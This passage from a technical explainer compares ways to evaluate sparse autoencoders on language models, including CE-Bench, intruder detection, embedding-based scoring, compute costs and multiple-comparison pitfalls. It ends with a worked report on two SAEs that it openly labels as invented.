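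Wang and colleagues suspected that unsuitable latents had hidden a stronger relationship, so they repeated the analysis with latents that strongly affected the model's next-token predictions when amplified. Steering improved by about 50 per cent over the best earlier way of choosing latents, but tau dropped to about zero.

CE-Bench approximates the same readability score, so it has the same problem. A high combined score is only weak evidence that an SAE will be good for steering, so someone who wants to steer a model should measure steering directly.

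### Readability without descriptions

When a judge scores a latent through a written description, a low score can mean that the latent is confusing or that the description is bad. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) score latents without a description. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which texts activate it, even if that person can't put the pattern into words.

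In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five short passages and has to find the odd one out. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. The tokens that activated the latent are marked, and random tokens in the intruder are marked too so that a lack of marks doesn't give it away.

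Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs on a small model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent when the passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80 per cent for a third of the latents and below 30 per cent for one in seven. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, but its scores were usually lower.

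On the same 56 latents, human intruder scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with detection, the older kind of test that SAEBench uses. With so few latents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the humans and judges were doing different tasks. Still, the result gives some idea of how far SAEBench's score, and therefore CE-Bench's, may be from what people find readable.

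Intruder detection still needs a human or a language model. The second method by Paulo and Belrose uses only a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. If a new passage that activates the latent has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with other activating passages and 0.4 with non-activating ones, its margin is 0.2. The score measures how well these margins separate activating from non-activating passages. The method is fast and, like CE-Bench, needs no language-model judge, but its correlation with human scores was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embeddings capture the general context but miss the token that matters.

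Intruder detection is most useful in a CE-Bench report when it is run on both the latents that scored highest on story pairs and a random sample of live latents. If the first group did much better, the CE-Bench score would reflect only the readable part of the SAE. The test doesn't show whether a latent represents an abstract concept, since a latent for a single word passes easily.

### The case for doing less

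The full procedure takes a lot of compute. Chanin needed about three hours on one high-end GPU to train an SAE on 300 million tokens. At that rate, training three seeds for each of two designs would take about 18 hours. Evaluation would add 20 to 40 minutes per SAE for RAVEL and about as long for sparse probing. That is reasonable for a final comparison, but for someone trying 100 settings with three seeds each, training alone would take about 900 hours.

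Reporting more diagnostics also produces more false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference that isn't real, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. And since metrics hardly agree on similar SAEs, an author who computes enough metrics can usually find one that favours the preferred design. Choosing the metrics and thresholds before seeing any results helps with both problems.

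Gulko and colleagues claim less for CE-Bench than its headline results might suggest. They call it a "lightweight filter" for use during development and say that a final evaluation should report several metrics, including theirs. CE-Bench is easier to defend as a filter. If CE-Bench and SAEBench scores follow bell curves with the published correlation of 0.70, then of 48 SAEs, the one with the best SAEBench score would be in CE-Bench's top half roughly 98 per cent of the time and in its top quarter roughly 88 per cent. A researcher could discard half the candidates with little risk of losing the best one, at least by SAEBench's standard. However, ranking by L0 alone would keep the best SAE in the top half about 92 per cent of the time, and it requires no extra computation.

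A sensible compromise is to use steps 1 to 4 on every SAE and save the rest for the few that survive.

### A worked report on two invented SAEs

The two SAEs in this example, Alder and Birch, and all their numbers are invented. Both are batch-top-k SAEs with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. S is L0, and α is 0.25.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| C | 110 | 95 |
| I | 190 | 175 |
| S | 40 | 80 |
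| Combined score | 290 | 250 |
| Length of decoder directions | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C + I, corrected for that length | 270 | 270 |

Alder leads by 40 points. Thirty of them come from its shorter decoder directions, which inflate the latents' values. The other ten come from its lower L0, because the penalty is 10 points for Alder and 20 for Birch. After correcting for both differences, the two SAEs score the same on the stories.

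To compare the designs fairly, the researcher trains both at an L0 of 80, with three seeds each, and corrects all scores for decoder length. With three seeds, a difference has to be about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds to be reliable at the 95 per cent level.

| Diagnostic (average of three seeds) | Alder | Birch | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C + I | 262 | 270 | 14 |
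| Explained variance | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Dead latents | 31% | 6% | 5 points |
| Story pairs won by the most frequent winner | 41% | 2% | 7 points |
| C, opposed stories | 96 | 95 | 7 |
| C, same-side stories | 78 | 41 | 7 |
| C, random SAE with the same L0 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Automated interpretability | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| RAVEL | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Intruder detection, winning latents | 84% | 81% | 7 points |
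| Intruder detection, random live latents | 48% | 63% | 7 points |

C + I and automated interpretability don't distinguish the two designs. Both SAEs score far above the random one, so both have learned something. But Alder's C is almost as high for two stories from the same side as for opposed stories, so most of it comes from differences between any two stories. One latent has the largest activation difference in 41 per cent of Alder's story pairs, and the researcher finds that it fires on "no", "not" and "nothing".

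Alder's winning latents are as readable as Birch's, but its other latents are clearly less readable, and nearly a third of all its latents never fire. Alder also reconstructs the activations less well and does worse when the researcher uses its latents to edit facts. Birch is the better choice for finding or changing concepts, even though its combined score started 40 points lower.
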